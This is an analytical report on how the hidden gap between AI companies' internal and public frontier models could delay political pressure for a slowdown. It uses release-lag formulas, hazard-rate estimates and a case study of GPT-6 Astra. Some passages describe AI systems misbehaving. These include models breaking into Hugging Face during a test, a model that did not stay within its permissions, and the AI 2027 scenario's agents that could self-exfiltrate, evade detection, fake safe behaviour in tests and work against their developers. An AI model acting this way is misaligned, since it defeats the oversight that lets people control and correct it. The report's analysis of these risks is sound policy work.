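# How Hidden Frontier AI Capability Affects Political Pressure to Slow AI Development

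## What the public sees and what AI companies run in private

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, even if only the company that built it can use it. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They use new models internally before selling them, so the public usually gets access weeks or months after the companies' engineers do. Some models go only to selected customers, and a few may never go on sale.

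Some politicians, researchers and employees of these companies want AI development to go more slowly. In this report, a slowdown is a law, order, agreement or company decision that makes frontier development slower than it would otherwise be. Whether a slowdown happens depends partly on political pressure, which depends partly on what people know. If voters and legislators react to the AI they can see while companies keep their best systems private, they may not react until those systems are well past the level of capability that would have prompted a reaction.

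The difference between public and private models was in the news by late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff disagree about whether to release future frontier models at all. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test scores, so their accounts are its only evidence for the size of the difference.

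### GPT-6 Astra, from training to the $20 plan

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September 2026, is a good model to follow through the stages because OpenAI wrote about it several times before releasing it.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and receives a reward when it completes a task. Some of these tasks involve running code or using tools, so a model can do damage during training. In the summer of 2026, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according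 to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered some of Astra's training, though Astra had no part in the break-in.

The public first heard how capable Astra might be when OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August. After tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Critical is the level above High in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for sorting models by how dangerous their abilities are. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating,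 OpenAI's first for any model.

Internal deployment comes between training and release. It is the use of a model only within the company that built it, for example to write code or do AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it in nearly the same way. The main source on Astra is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document the company published about the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, and required models to pass them before internal use. Astra then went through a period of restricted use before staff in general could use it as a coding agent, a system that writes and runs code with little supervision. The card gives no starting date for these steps, so outsiders cannot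 work out from it how long OpenAI's engineers had Astra before customers did. OpenAI was certainly testing the model at least 27 days before launch, the time between the August announcement and 3 September.

In a limited release, a company gives a model to selected outside partners but not to the general public. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went to "a limited set of organizations" on 3 September. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that a day later OpenAI began giving Astra to business customers and to individuals on its $100 and $200 monthly plans. That was already a public release, in which anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. Subscribers on the $20 plan got access within days, but only in ChatGPT's work and coding tools and not in ordinary chat, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most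 powerful AI model is now available*.

Most people who use ChatGPT without paying still had no access to Astra. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* listed the free plan and the cheap Go plan as excluded, and put the $20 plan's limit at roughly five to 45 messages in five hours. OpenAI had handled the previous generation similarly. According to Digital Trends, free users never received GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model at the time, and got a lighter model called Luna about a month later. A model can therefore meet the definition of public even though much of the public has never used it.

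### Why companies hold models back

Safety testing is the reason companies give most readily for keeping models private before release. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) write that companies spend months testing and refining the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini internally, and the paper approves of this practice. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself.

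Cost also matters. OpenAI charges outside developers $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that Astra takes in and $50 per million that it produces, and limits use on every consumer plan. Safety monitoring adds to the expense. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models in training and testing takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for similar monitoring of the released model.

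A company may also prefer to keep a good model for itself. If a model speeds up AI research, selling it gives rivals the same advantage. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted that this motive would grow as models improved, to the point where some systems would never be used outside the company. They acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how companies used their models internally. Delaney and Acharya gave a small existing example. Google's engineers had a coding assistant, trained on the company's proprietary data, that Google did not sell.

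Another reason to keep a model private is fear of what customers might do with it. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, and OpenAI did not want to give everyone that ability at once. But keeping a model internal protects only against outside users. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, lists dangers that remain: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

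How long a model stays hidden depends partly on which of these motives applies. Safety testing usually ends, and a model held back because of its price can get cheaper. The competitive motive is stronger for models that are better at research, and a model that its developer cannot control may have no release date. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plan in August 2026 to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its strongest line.

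### The visibility gap

The visibility gap is the difference between the best AI capability that exists and the best the public can observe. It has two parts. Release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. Dilution is capability that the company removes or blocks in the public version through safeguards, restricted access or a smaller model.

A little notation shows how they combine. Let C(t) be the best capability in existence at date t. Suppose the public gets each model L months late, with an amount of capability D taken out. What the public can observe is then C(t − L) − D, and the gap is

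G(t) = [C(t) − C(t − L)] + D.

The part in brackets is the progress that companies made during the last L months. A three-month lag therefore hides much more when progress is fast than when it is slow, even if companies keep the same release schedule. The formula treats capability as one number, but a public model can equal the private one at writing and fall far short of it at hacking, so D has to be judged separately for each skill.

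Astra's scores illustrate the lag between private testing and public release. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, OpenAI measured 57.9% for Astra and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so in August OpenAI's customers were using a model about 20 points behind one the company was already testing. But the public could also buy models from other companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 55.8% in the same table, so the best competing model was only about two points behind Astra when Astra went on sale. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they show how one company's release can narrow the gap between what the public can use and what another company keeps private.

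AI companies weaken their public models most clearly in hacking. The version of Astra sold to subscribers reviews code and helps fix it, but refuses advanced tasks such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI limited those abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Anthropic had already sold a model with similar limits, Claude Fable 5, whose filters detect hacking requests and pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in the system card that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Mythos 5, tested without those safeguards, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills like exploit development, but only modestly higher than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had introduced Mythos Preview in April as the company's most capable model to date.

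People can learn something about a model without using it. OpenAI published its concern about Astra almost four weeks before launch. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a Claude model that is not on sale. Both companies chose what to show. A disclosure rule would limit that choice by creating a legal or voluntary duty to report facts about models or incidents to a regulator or the public.

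The incident disclosure lag is the time between a harmful event involving a model, such as an accident or misuse, and the day the public learns of it. It should be measured separately from the delay before release, because it can be long for a model that has been on sale for a year and short for one that nobody outside the company has used. People can learn what a model does on request once it is released, but they may learn what it does unprompted only through an incident.

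### Why forecasters care

A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing AI research without human help. Forecasters usually extend trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. But a government that restricts training, or a company that stops it, breaks the trend. Every forecast therefore contains an assumption about politics, even if only that nobody will intervene.

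The public reacts to the AI capability it perceives, not to actual capability, C(t). The simplest way to include politics in a forecast is to assume a reaction once C(t) reaches a certain level. If perception trails capability, a public with the same tolerance for risk will react later than that forecast predicts. Suppose the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every four months, and the public's impression is six months out of date. When the public's impression reaches the alarming level, the best model will be able to complete tasks nearly three times as long. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have made the best-known version of this argument.

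Perceived capability is also only one of the things that might affect politics. Delaney and Acharya point to nuclear power, which grew steadily through the 1960s and 1970s until a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979. That accident and the one at Chernobyl seven years later brought a backlash and, they say, rules so strict that construction of new plants in the United States stalled until 2013. They leave out rising construction costs, which also hurt the industry. Still, on their account the public responded to accidents rather than to the number or power of the reactors.

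An endogenous trigger is a political reaction caused by AI progress itself, as opposed to an outside event such as a war or recession. After the Axios story about unreleased models in November 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas urged fellow Democrats to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A news story about models the public had never used set off this endogenous reaction. Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or lobby, as distinct from their opinion on it. A large majority may favour slower AI development but still vote on the basis of food prices.

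### The claim in four links

The claim under test is a chain, and each link needs evidence of its own:

1. Capability is hidden. The best models are substantially ahead of what the public can observe. Release dates, and test scores for private and public versions, can confirm or refute this.
2. Perception lags. Because of the gap, people believe AI to be less capable than it is. Opinion surveys bear on this, and the link could fail even with a large gap if leaks, announcements and published scores keep people informed. It could also fail in the other direction, since people who have never used a frontier model may imagine something stronger than what exists.
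3. Pressure comes late. Voters, legislators and campaigners demand limits later than they would if they knew the true state of the frontier. The dates of political events, set beside the dates of releases and incidents, are the main evidence. If accidents or lost jobs drive the demand, hidden capability matters less and the incident disclosure lag may matter more.
4. A slowdown comes late or not at all. Late pressure may meet an industry that has already finished the models people wanted to stop. But a company can also slow down before any public demand, because its own staff see what the public does not. OpenAI's two-week pause in training was a small slowdown of this kind.

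## The theory of how a hidden frontier could delay a slowdown

Most of the argument comes from the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 its founder, former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, published an essay on secrecy and, with four co-authors, a scenario about a secret AI project. In mid-2026 the group added a post on whether a company that already uses a model internally should make the public wait for it. All three rely on reasoning and guesswork about how voters and legislators would react, so they explain how a delay could happen without showing that it does.

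### Why a company would hide AGI

In the AI Futures Project essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo says he thinks there is a good chance that a company will train artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of the decade. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task. He expects its existence to stay secret for some months by default, because only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the newest system could do.

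In 2025 he guessed that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard about it, but he gave no measurements. His guess covers the time until a capability is announced, which can come before its release, as OpenAI's warning about Astra did.

He predicts that leaders of a company with AGI would keep the secret for longer than that, or try to, while using the system to build better ones. They would fear a public backlash and rivals racing harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear being shut down or slowed. If that fear is real, release lag would grow as models approached the level that would alarm people, rather than being a fixed delay from testing and product schedules, because the discovery of those models would hurt the company most.

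AGI could also make secrets easier to keep. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know about it, and a company can monitor AI workers far more closely than human ones. Kokotajlo acknowledges that AGI would be hard to conceal if training it required constant learning from millions of customers. He doesn't discuss money, which may be a larger obstacle. Frontier companies raise billions of dollars from investors, who will want to know why a company spending so much has nothing new to sell.

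Kokotajlo's historical comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. He writes that its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut their funding. Soviet spies still kept Stalin better informed about it than American legislators were. Kokotajlo expects something similar with AGI, where the Chinese government finds out but American voters, who could demand a slowdown, do not.

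The first half of this argument has some support. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Rodriguez's September 2025 interview, Kokotajlo says that security staff at AI companies assume China has probably already got into their systems, though this is a second-hand account of anonymous people's suspicions. The second half is weaker, because the Manhattan Project was a wartime government programme with no customers, whereas AI companies compete for customers and publicity.

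Kokotajlo used to hold the opposite view. He thought openness would make the race more intense, so that whoever cut the most corners on safety would win. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, so secrecy gains little. His change of mind depends on that empirical claim, because news of a rival's breakthrough can't speed companies up much if they are already buying all the chips they can get, but it can if some are holding back. He would use public reporting duties, among other measures, to let the public know what the newest systems can do and let outside scientists study them, while keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from terrorists. He says he is not confident in the argument as a whole.

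Kokotajlo's essay is mainly about losing control of AI and about a small group gaining too much power, but it also implies a political delay, because the few officials who knew about the project would protect it. He expects the company to tell the President, because a President who heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. He thinks a President who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could help suppress or discredit the story.

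### Secrecy in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-authors aimed for an accurate prediction, using trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They consider the story through the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. Nearly all of its material on secrecy is set in 2027, so it is best read as a detailed statement of how they think secrecy would delay a slowdown.

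The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In January 2027 its safety team finds that a new model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. OpenBrain decides not to release it, partly because of the danger and partly to concentrate on using the model for its own research. Outside the company, the only people who know the full extent of Agent-2's abilities are a few dozen US officials and Chinese spies, who steal the model in February. By March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than the best human programmers.

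In the story, most academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate in May how fast AI is improving, partly because few people have access to the newest models and partly because the truth sounds like science fiction. Only the first cause is a visibility gap. Releasing Agent-3 might have helped with the second, but people can see a demonstration and still not believe what it implies. Even official testers lack access to the newest models, because OpenBrain promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment but defined deployment as external deployment only.

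Competition ends part of the secrecy in July. Other American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by giving the public Agent-3-mini, a weaker and ten times cheaper version of Agent-3, about four months after the original. The trailing companies also ask for rules to slow OpenBrain, but by then it has the President's support. Even without knowing about the secret models, 60% of the public disapproves of OpenBrain and 25% approves, with the disapproval coming mostly from fear for jobs.

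In the scenario *AI 2027*, a whistleblower gives *The New York Times* a memo in October about Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human and that OpenBrain's own researchers suspect of working against them. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up a committee of company and government representatives to oversee OpenBrain, but the committee is not required to stop any of the company's work.

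The story then has two endings, both of which follow the same leak and public anger. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A month later most Americans favour negotiating with China, but the President continues the race anyway. In the other, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and shuts it down. Public pressure gets the government involved in the decision, but the outcome then depends on a few votes. There is also little time to act, since the AI Futures Project describes December 2027, two months after the leak, as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control.

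By that December, people dismiss the new warnings because older ones about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes have not come true. If people do behave this way, publishing every worrying test result early could use up public attention before the result that matters.

### The case against delaying release

By mid-2026 Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the general public for four months. The US government had used export controls to delay another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, and had restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The AI Futures Project wrote *Beware delaying public deployment* in response. The group tentatively recommends against delaying a public release without also slowing development and internal use.

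A company first uses a new model internally, where it does AI research and helps build a more capable successor, which the company then releases. If an AI were able to seize control, the harm might come only after release, but the successor's goals depend on the model that did the research. A safety check just before release comes after that model has finished its work. By then the successor may be good enough to fake safe behaviour in tests, and companies and governments may want its abilities too much to wait.

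The post also argues that a large gap between private and public models makes AI more likely to advance faster than society can understand and react to it. In *AI 2027*, only one company and a few senior officials see the fastest progress while public models are months behind, and the group thinks this contributes to the lack of effective action. It thinks a limited release to selected partners would not help much, because people learn what a model can do through broad use. It would prefer companies to publicly release models that can nearly automate AI research before using them for their own research, which would make release lag zero or even negative.

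The post addresses several objections, including that people might use a powerful public model to make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. The group thinks delaying release probably reduces this risk in the short term, for the first models that could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands. It is less sure about the effect over one to five years, because earlier releases teach people about the risks and give more defenders the same tools. A company could instead keep its public models well behind permanently, so that defenders with private access always had the advantage. That would take discipline and be very expensive, and a sudden jump in public capability later would catch society unprepared.

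The objection about rivals is harder to answer. Competitors can use a public model to do their own AI research, or train their models on its outputs (distillation). That brings advanced AI closer and shrinks the leader's advantage. The post calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" and guesses, without a calculation, that the benefits outweigh it. Companies might be able to block the use of their models for frontier research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

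Some people may also support a delayed release because they see it as a first step towards delaying internal use and development. The group thinks this could work and asks only that they admit this motive, at least to themselves. This concession is important for anyone who wants a slowdown, because a government that has never delayed a release may be less likely to delay a training run.

Kokotajlo's essay mainly recommends giving the public information about the newest models, which would help criminals and rivals less than full access. The post recommends giving the public the models themselves, which is riskier but harder to dismiss as company hype.

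### A simple model of the delay

A small model makes the size of the effect easier to judge. It is an illustration, with round numbers and a single scale for capability. As before, C(t) is the best capability in existence at date t, L is the release lag and D is what dilution removes. The public sees

P(t) = C(t − L) − D.

Suppose that a political reaction starts when P reaches some threshold, and that C grows at a steady rate r. The private frontier gets there first. After L months the public receives a version of that model, but it is still D points short, and progress needs another D/r months to make up the difference. The reaction therefore comes late by

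delay = L + D/r.

The private frontier keeps improving during that time. When the reaction starts, it has passed the threshold by the delay multiplied by the rate of progress:

overshoot = rL + D.

Suppose the release lag is 4 months, the dilution is 2 points and progress is 15 points a year, about the rate that the research institute Epoch AI has measured on its index of AI capabilities. Progress is then 1.25 points a month, so making up the dilution takes 1.6 months. Together with the release lag, that makes a delay of 5.6 months. At 1.25 points a month, the overshoot is 7 points.

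At 30 points a year, the missing 2 points take only 0.8 months to make up, so the delay falls to 4.8 months, but the overshoot rises to 12 points. Faster progress brings the reaction sooner after the threshold, but the private frontier is more advanced by the time the reaction comes. However fast progress gets, the delay never falls below L, and the overshoot can grow without limit. Someone who tracked only the delay would therefore conclude that the problem was shrinking, even as the overshoot grew.

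Assuming a steady rate probably understates the overshoot, because AI may speed up its own development. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that speed, a four-month lag would hide about 17 years of progress, though Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to reach limits well before that point.

Dilution is also unlikely to stay constant for some skills. When a company blocks hacking requests, the block applies to the next model too. The public version may then stay at about the same level in hacking while the private one keeps improving, so D in the formula grows every month. The public would never reach the threshold by using the product, so only an announcement, a leak or an incident could cause a reaction to that ability.

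### Adding chance to the model

People don't all become alarmed on the same day, so it's more realistic to assume that crossing the threshold raises the odds of a slowdown. Suppose the hazard rate of a slowdown is 10% a year below the threshold and 60% above it. When the hazard rate is constant, the chance of a slowdown is the same in every short period of equal length, as long as one hasn't happened yet. Over T years at rate h, the total chance is 1 − e^(−hT).

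Without a visibility gap, the higher rate applies as soon as the private frontier crosses the threshold, and the chance of a slowdown over the next 5.6 months is about 24%. With the gap, the lower rate continues through those months and the chance is about 5%.

Whether a slowdown comes in time matters more. If the real danger begins 15 points above the threshold, a slowdown has to start before the private frontier reaches that level. The table gives the chance that it does, under the same assumptions.

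| | 15 points a year | 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in the reaction | 5.6 months | 4.8 months |
| Overshoot | 7 points | 12 points |
| Time from threshold to danger level | 12 months | 6 months |
| Chance of a slowdown in time, no gap | 45% | 26% |
| Chance of a slowdown in time, with gap | 31% | 10% |

The gap reduces the chance of a timely slowdown by about a third at the slower rate and by almost two thirds at the faster rate, even though the delay is shorter then.

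These results depend heavily on how strongly people react, and the delay matters less if the reaction is weak. If crossing the threshold raised the rate from 10% to only 20% a year, the same 5.6-month delay would cut the chance in that period from 9% to 5%.

The model also gives some idea of how serious the objection about rivals is. If companies released models two months sooner, L would fall from 4 months to 2 and, with progress at 15 points a year, the chance of a slowdown in time would rise from 31% to 36%. The whole gain would disappear if the earlier releases also helped rivals enough to raise the pace of progress to about 18 points a year. That is a fairly small speed-up, so the AI Futures Project's guess that the benefits of release outweigh the harm from helping rivals needs more support than the post gives it. Publishing information about a model instead of releasing it would help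 rivals less, so the trade-off would be less severe.

### Reasons the delay could be shorter, or not matter

A sudden revelation may provoke a stronger reaction than gradual releases. People get used to a series of small improvements, whereas in *AI 2027* they learn all at once, from a leak, about a secret AI system that could do most office jobs and may be working against its makers. In the model, the later reaction would have to be about 1.7 times as strong as the earlier one to make up for the lost time at 15 points a year, and more than four times as strong at 30 points a year. A shock could plausibly produce the first increase, but the second is much harder to believe. The shock also might not happen, since it depends on a whistleblower or an accident.

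Competition can force companies to release their models. OpenBrain has a comfortable lead for most of *AI 2027*, but *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) acknowledges that several companies were competing for first place in the real market at the beginning of 2026. Its scenario puts two rivals only one month behind the leader. If either rival released its best model immediately and without weakening it, the public would be one month behind the frontier even if the leader released nothing. At 15 points a year, the overshoot would be just over one point. Competition has this effect only while companies want customers more than secrecy. If every leading company finds its best model more valuable for research than for sale, competition gives them all a reason to keep their models hidden.

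Competition also makes it harder for insiders to act on what they know. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, many people inside the AI companies wanted the government to step in, according to Fortune (2026), because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. Secrecy is also hard to maintain once a private model can affect computers outside the company, since its victims may discover it before its public release. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI had connected it to its own tests.

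Officials might also know about capabilities the public has not seen, and act on that knowledge. A government that tested every internal model would not have to wait for public releases and could react before the public demanded it. But in *AI 2027*, officials know about Agent-2 in February and respond by tightening security, because they are thinking about China. Access to the facts brings a slowdown forward only if the people who have it want one, or if someone can punish them for doing nothing. Kokotajlo's argument about the President supports the same conclusion.

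Insiders can also misjudge AI capability. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez about a METR experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools were speeding up their work when the tools were slowing it down. The experiment tested 2025 tools on a difficult kind of task, so its result may not apply to newer models. But it is a reason not to assume that insiders' view of capability is correct, and the public sometimes has good grounds for doubting what companies claim.

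### What a political reaction needs besides capability

In the model, public alarm rises with capability. Political scientists who study how governments set priorities have found a much less regular process. Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. In the first, a bad condition exists and some experts are worried, but the public has not noticed. A dramatic series of events then brings "alarmed discovery" and great enthusiasm for solving the problem. Interest later declines as people see what a solution would cost, and the problem often remains. Gupta (2015) explains that, on this view, the public's sense of crisis follows the cycle more than it follows real conditions.

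In the first stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, experts already know about a problem but the public isn't paying attention, even though the facts are available. This resembles the hidden-frontier argument without the secrecy, which suggests that some of the delay in the reaction to AI would remain even if companies published everything. Downs also thought that conditions were usually worse before the public noticed them than afterwards, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. By the time the public reacted to those problems, they were already improving. AI capability keeps growing while the public isn't paying attention, so a late reaction faces a harder problem than an early one would have.

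John Kingdon, a political scientist, introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem to the attention of government. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition. In his version, as given in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a particular place or group of people, and policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time.

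Steady progress in AI doesn't fit this definition. A rising test score is what these researchers call an indicator, a measurement that shows a problem changing, and indicators alone are often too weak to get attention. An intrusion into a named company fits much better. A leak about a dangerous private model would too, except that officials may have known about the model for months. If so, they have had time to prepare a defence, and some of them share the blame.

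However, DeLeo and colleagues point out that indicators can have almost the same effect as a sudden disaster when they pile up quickly, as they did in the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Rapid progress in AI might have a similar effect, but only if people can see it. With a long release lag, the indicators would pile up out of public view.

Even a real focusing event often changes little. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and that interest groups often responded by trying to widen or contain the debate. After an AI accident, campaigners would try to make it a question about all frontier development, while companies would have reason to present it as one firm's mistake. School shootings in the United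 States get a great deal of attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because opposing groups flood the debate with their own explanations. Governments are also more likely to act after several events that expose the same failure than after a single one.

The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska is an encouraging example for people who want to slow AI development. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress and producing the Oil Pollution Act the following year. But some laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes. Similarly, a legislature frightened by AI might fund more safety testing without slowing development.

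According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), which uses Kingdon's framework, policy adoption depends on three things: officials see a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and there is a political opening, such as an election or a change in public mood. Making frontier AI capability more visible mostly helps officials see the problem. The AI Futures Project has been working on a proposal, and in July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

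*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Hogwood, 1985) found that government activity on an issue, in the form of changes to agencies and other organisations, peaked when public concern was greatest or just after. If AI follows that pattern, a proposal still in draft when concern peaks may come too late to be adopted.

The illustration can account for this by treating the 60% rate as the product of how often alarming events come to light and how likely each one is to lead to a slowdown. Suppose that better proposals and better organised campaigners doubled that likelihood, raising the rate above the threshold to 120% a year. At 15 points of progress a year, the chance of a slowdown before the danger level would rise from 31% to about 50%, even with the visibility gap unchanged. Removing the gap entirely while keeping the 60% rate would raise it to 45%. With these assumptions, political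 preparation raises the chance of a slowdown about as much as complete openness does, and the two would reinforce each other.

### How timeline forecasts treat a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's published timeline models assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they exclude a slowdown by design. That assumption is reasonable for estimating how soon something could happen, but readers often take the estimate as a prediction of when it will happen.

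The group does adjust some of its results afterwards. When *AI 2027* appeared, its timeline model gave 2027 as one of the most likely years for an AI that could do any coding task as well as the best engineer at an AI company. Co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2030 after allowing for factors outside the model. This kind of adjustment is a judgement about everything the model omits, and it does not show when a political reaction would start or what would trigger it.

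Forecasters can be more explicit by using the hazard rates above. Suppose a technical model predicts that AI will gain a dangerous ability 12 months after it reaches the level that would alarm people. A forecaster who assumed that the public reacts to the real frontier would estimate a 55% chance that AI gains that ability with no slowdown. One who included the visibility gap would estimate 69%. The 14-percentage-point difference comes entirely from assumptions about what people can see and how strongly they respond. In the second forecast, a year with little political pressure is also weaker evidence that the public will not respond, because people may not yet have seen the models that would alarm them.

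## Measurements of the gap between internal and public models

The four-month release lag and two points of dilution are illustrative. Real figures are harder to find because companies say when a model goes on sale but rarely when their own staff started using it. Still, enough dates exist for a rough check. Better evidence appeared in the autumn of 2026, when unreleased models helped write mathematical proofs and OpenAI published figures on how fast its training was improving.

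### How long models stay private

The table lists models with a partly public history. Its dates come from developers' own documents or, where those give none, from press reports. A dash means that the company skipped the stage or gave no date for it.

| Model | First internal use | Announcement | Limited release | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | — | 19 July 2025 | — | — |
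| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | — | 9 June 2026 | — | June 2026 or later |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | — | — | Cancelled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | — | 17 November 2026 | — | 17 November 2026 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | September 2026 | — | None by 24 November 2026 |
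| Claude "research" version | By November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | — | None by 24 November 2026 |

Claude Mythos Preview is the only model whose internal use has an exact starting date. Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February 2026. The company announced it about six weeks later but gave access only to selected partners. Ordinary customers got nothing comparable until Claude Fable 5, a relative of Mythos with extra safeguards. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. If Fable 5 is about as good as Mythos Preview at everything its filters allow, the release lag was at least three and a half months. At 15 points a year, that lag amounts to a little over four points of hidden progress.

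OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to subscribers on its expensive plans four weeks after its warning of 7 August, but that is only a minimum for the lag, and the true figure was longer. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reported that outside experts had assessed the model before the warning, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun tightening security while it was still developing Astra.

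Kokotajlo guessed that it takes three to nine months for the public to hear about a capability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in about half his minimum, and OpenAI warned about Astra within days of getting its test results. Both companies had a reason to speak early, since people who defend computer systems need time to prepare for a model that is good at hacking. A company has no such reason to disclose a model that is only good at AI research, so these two cases probably understate the lag for the models that worry Kokotajlo most. The time until the public can use a model fits his range better, and Mythos falls near the bottom of it.

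Companies can also announce a capability long before they release it. In July 2025 OpenAI researchers said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. They announced this within days of the contest but said the company did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

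Averaging the lags of released models would give too low a figure, because it would leave out models that companies never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved that model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its permissions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the release of its successor to 17 November, seven weeks after the *Journal* report. The successor's dates do not show how long OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

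### Mathematics, where the gap is easiest to see

Ordinary tests can no longer measure the gap between public and private models in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, so a private model could score at most two points higher, however much better it was. Researchers could still measure a larger gap using unsolved problems.

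On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports 706 significant results, while *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems. OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of those problems fully and special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues think at least three of the results are important enough for a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

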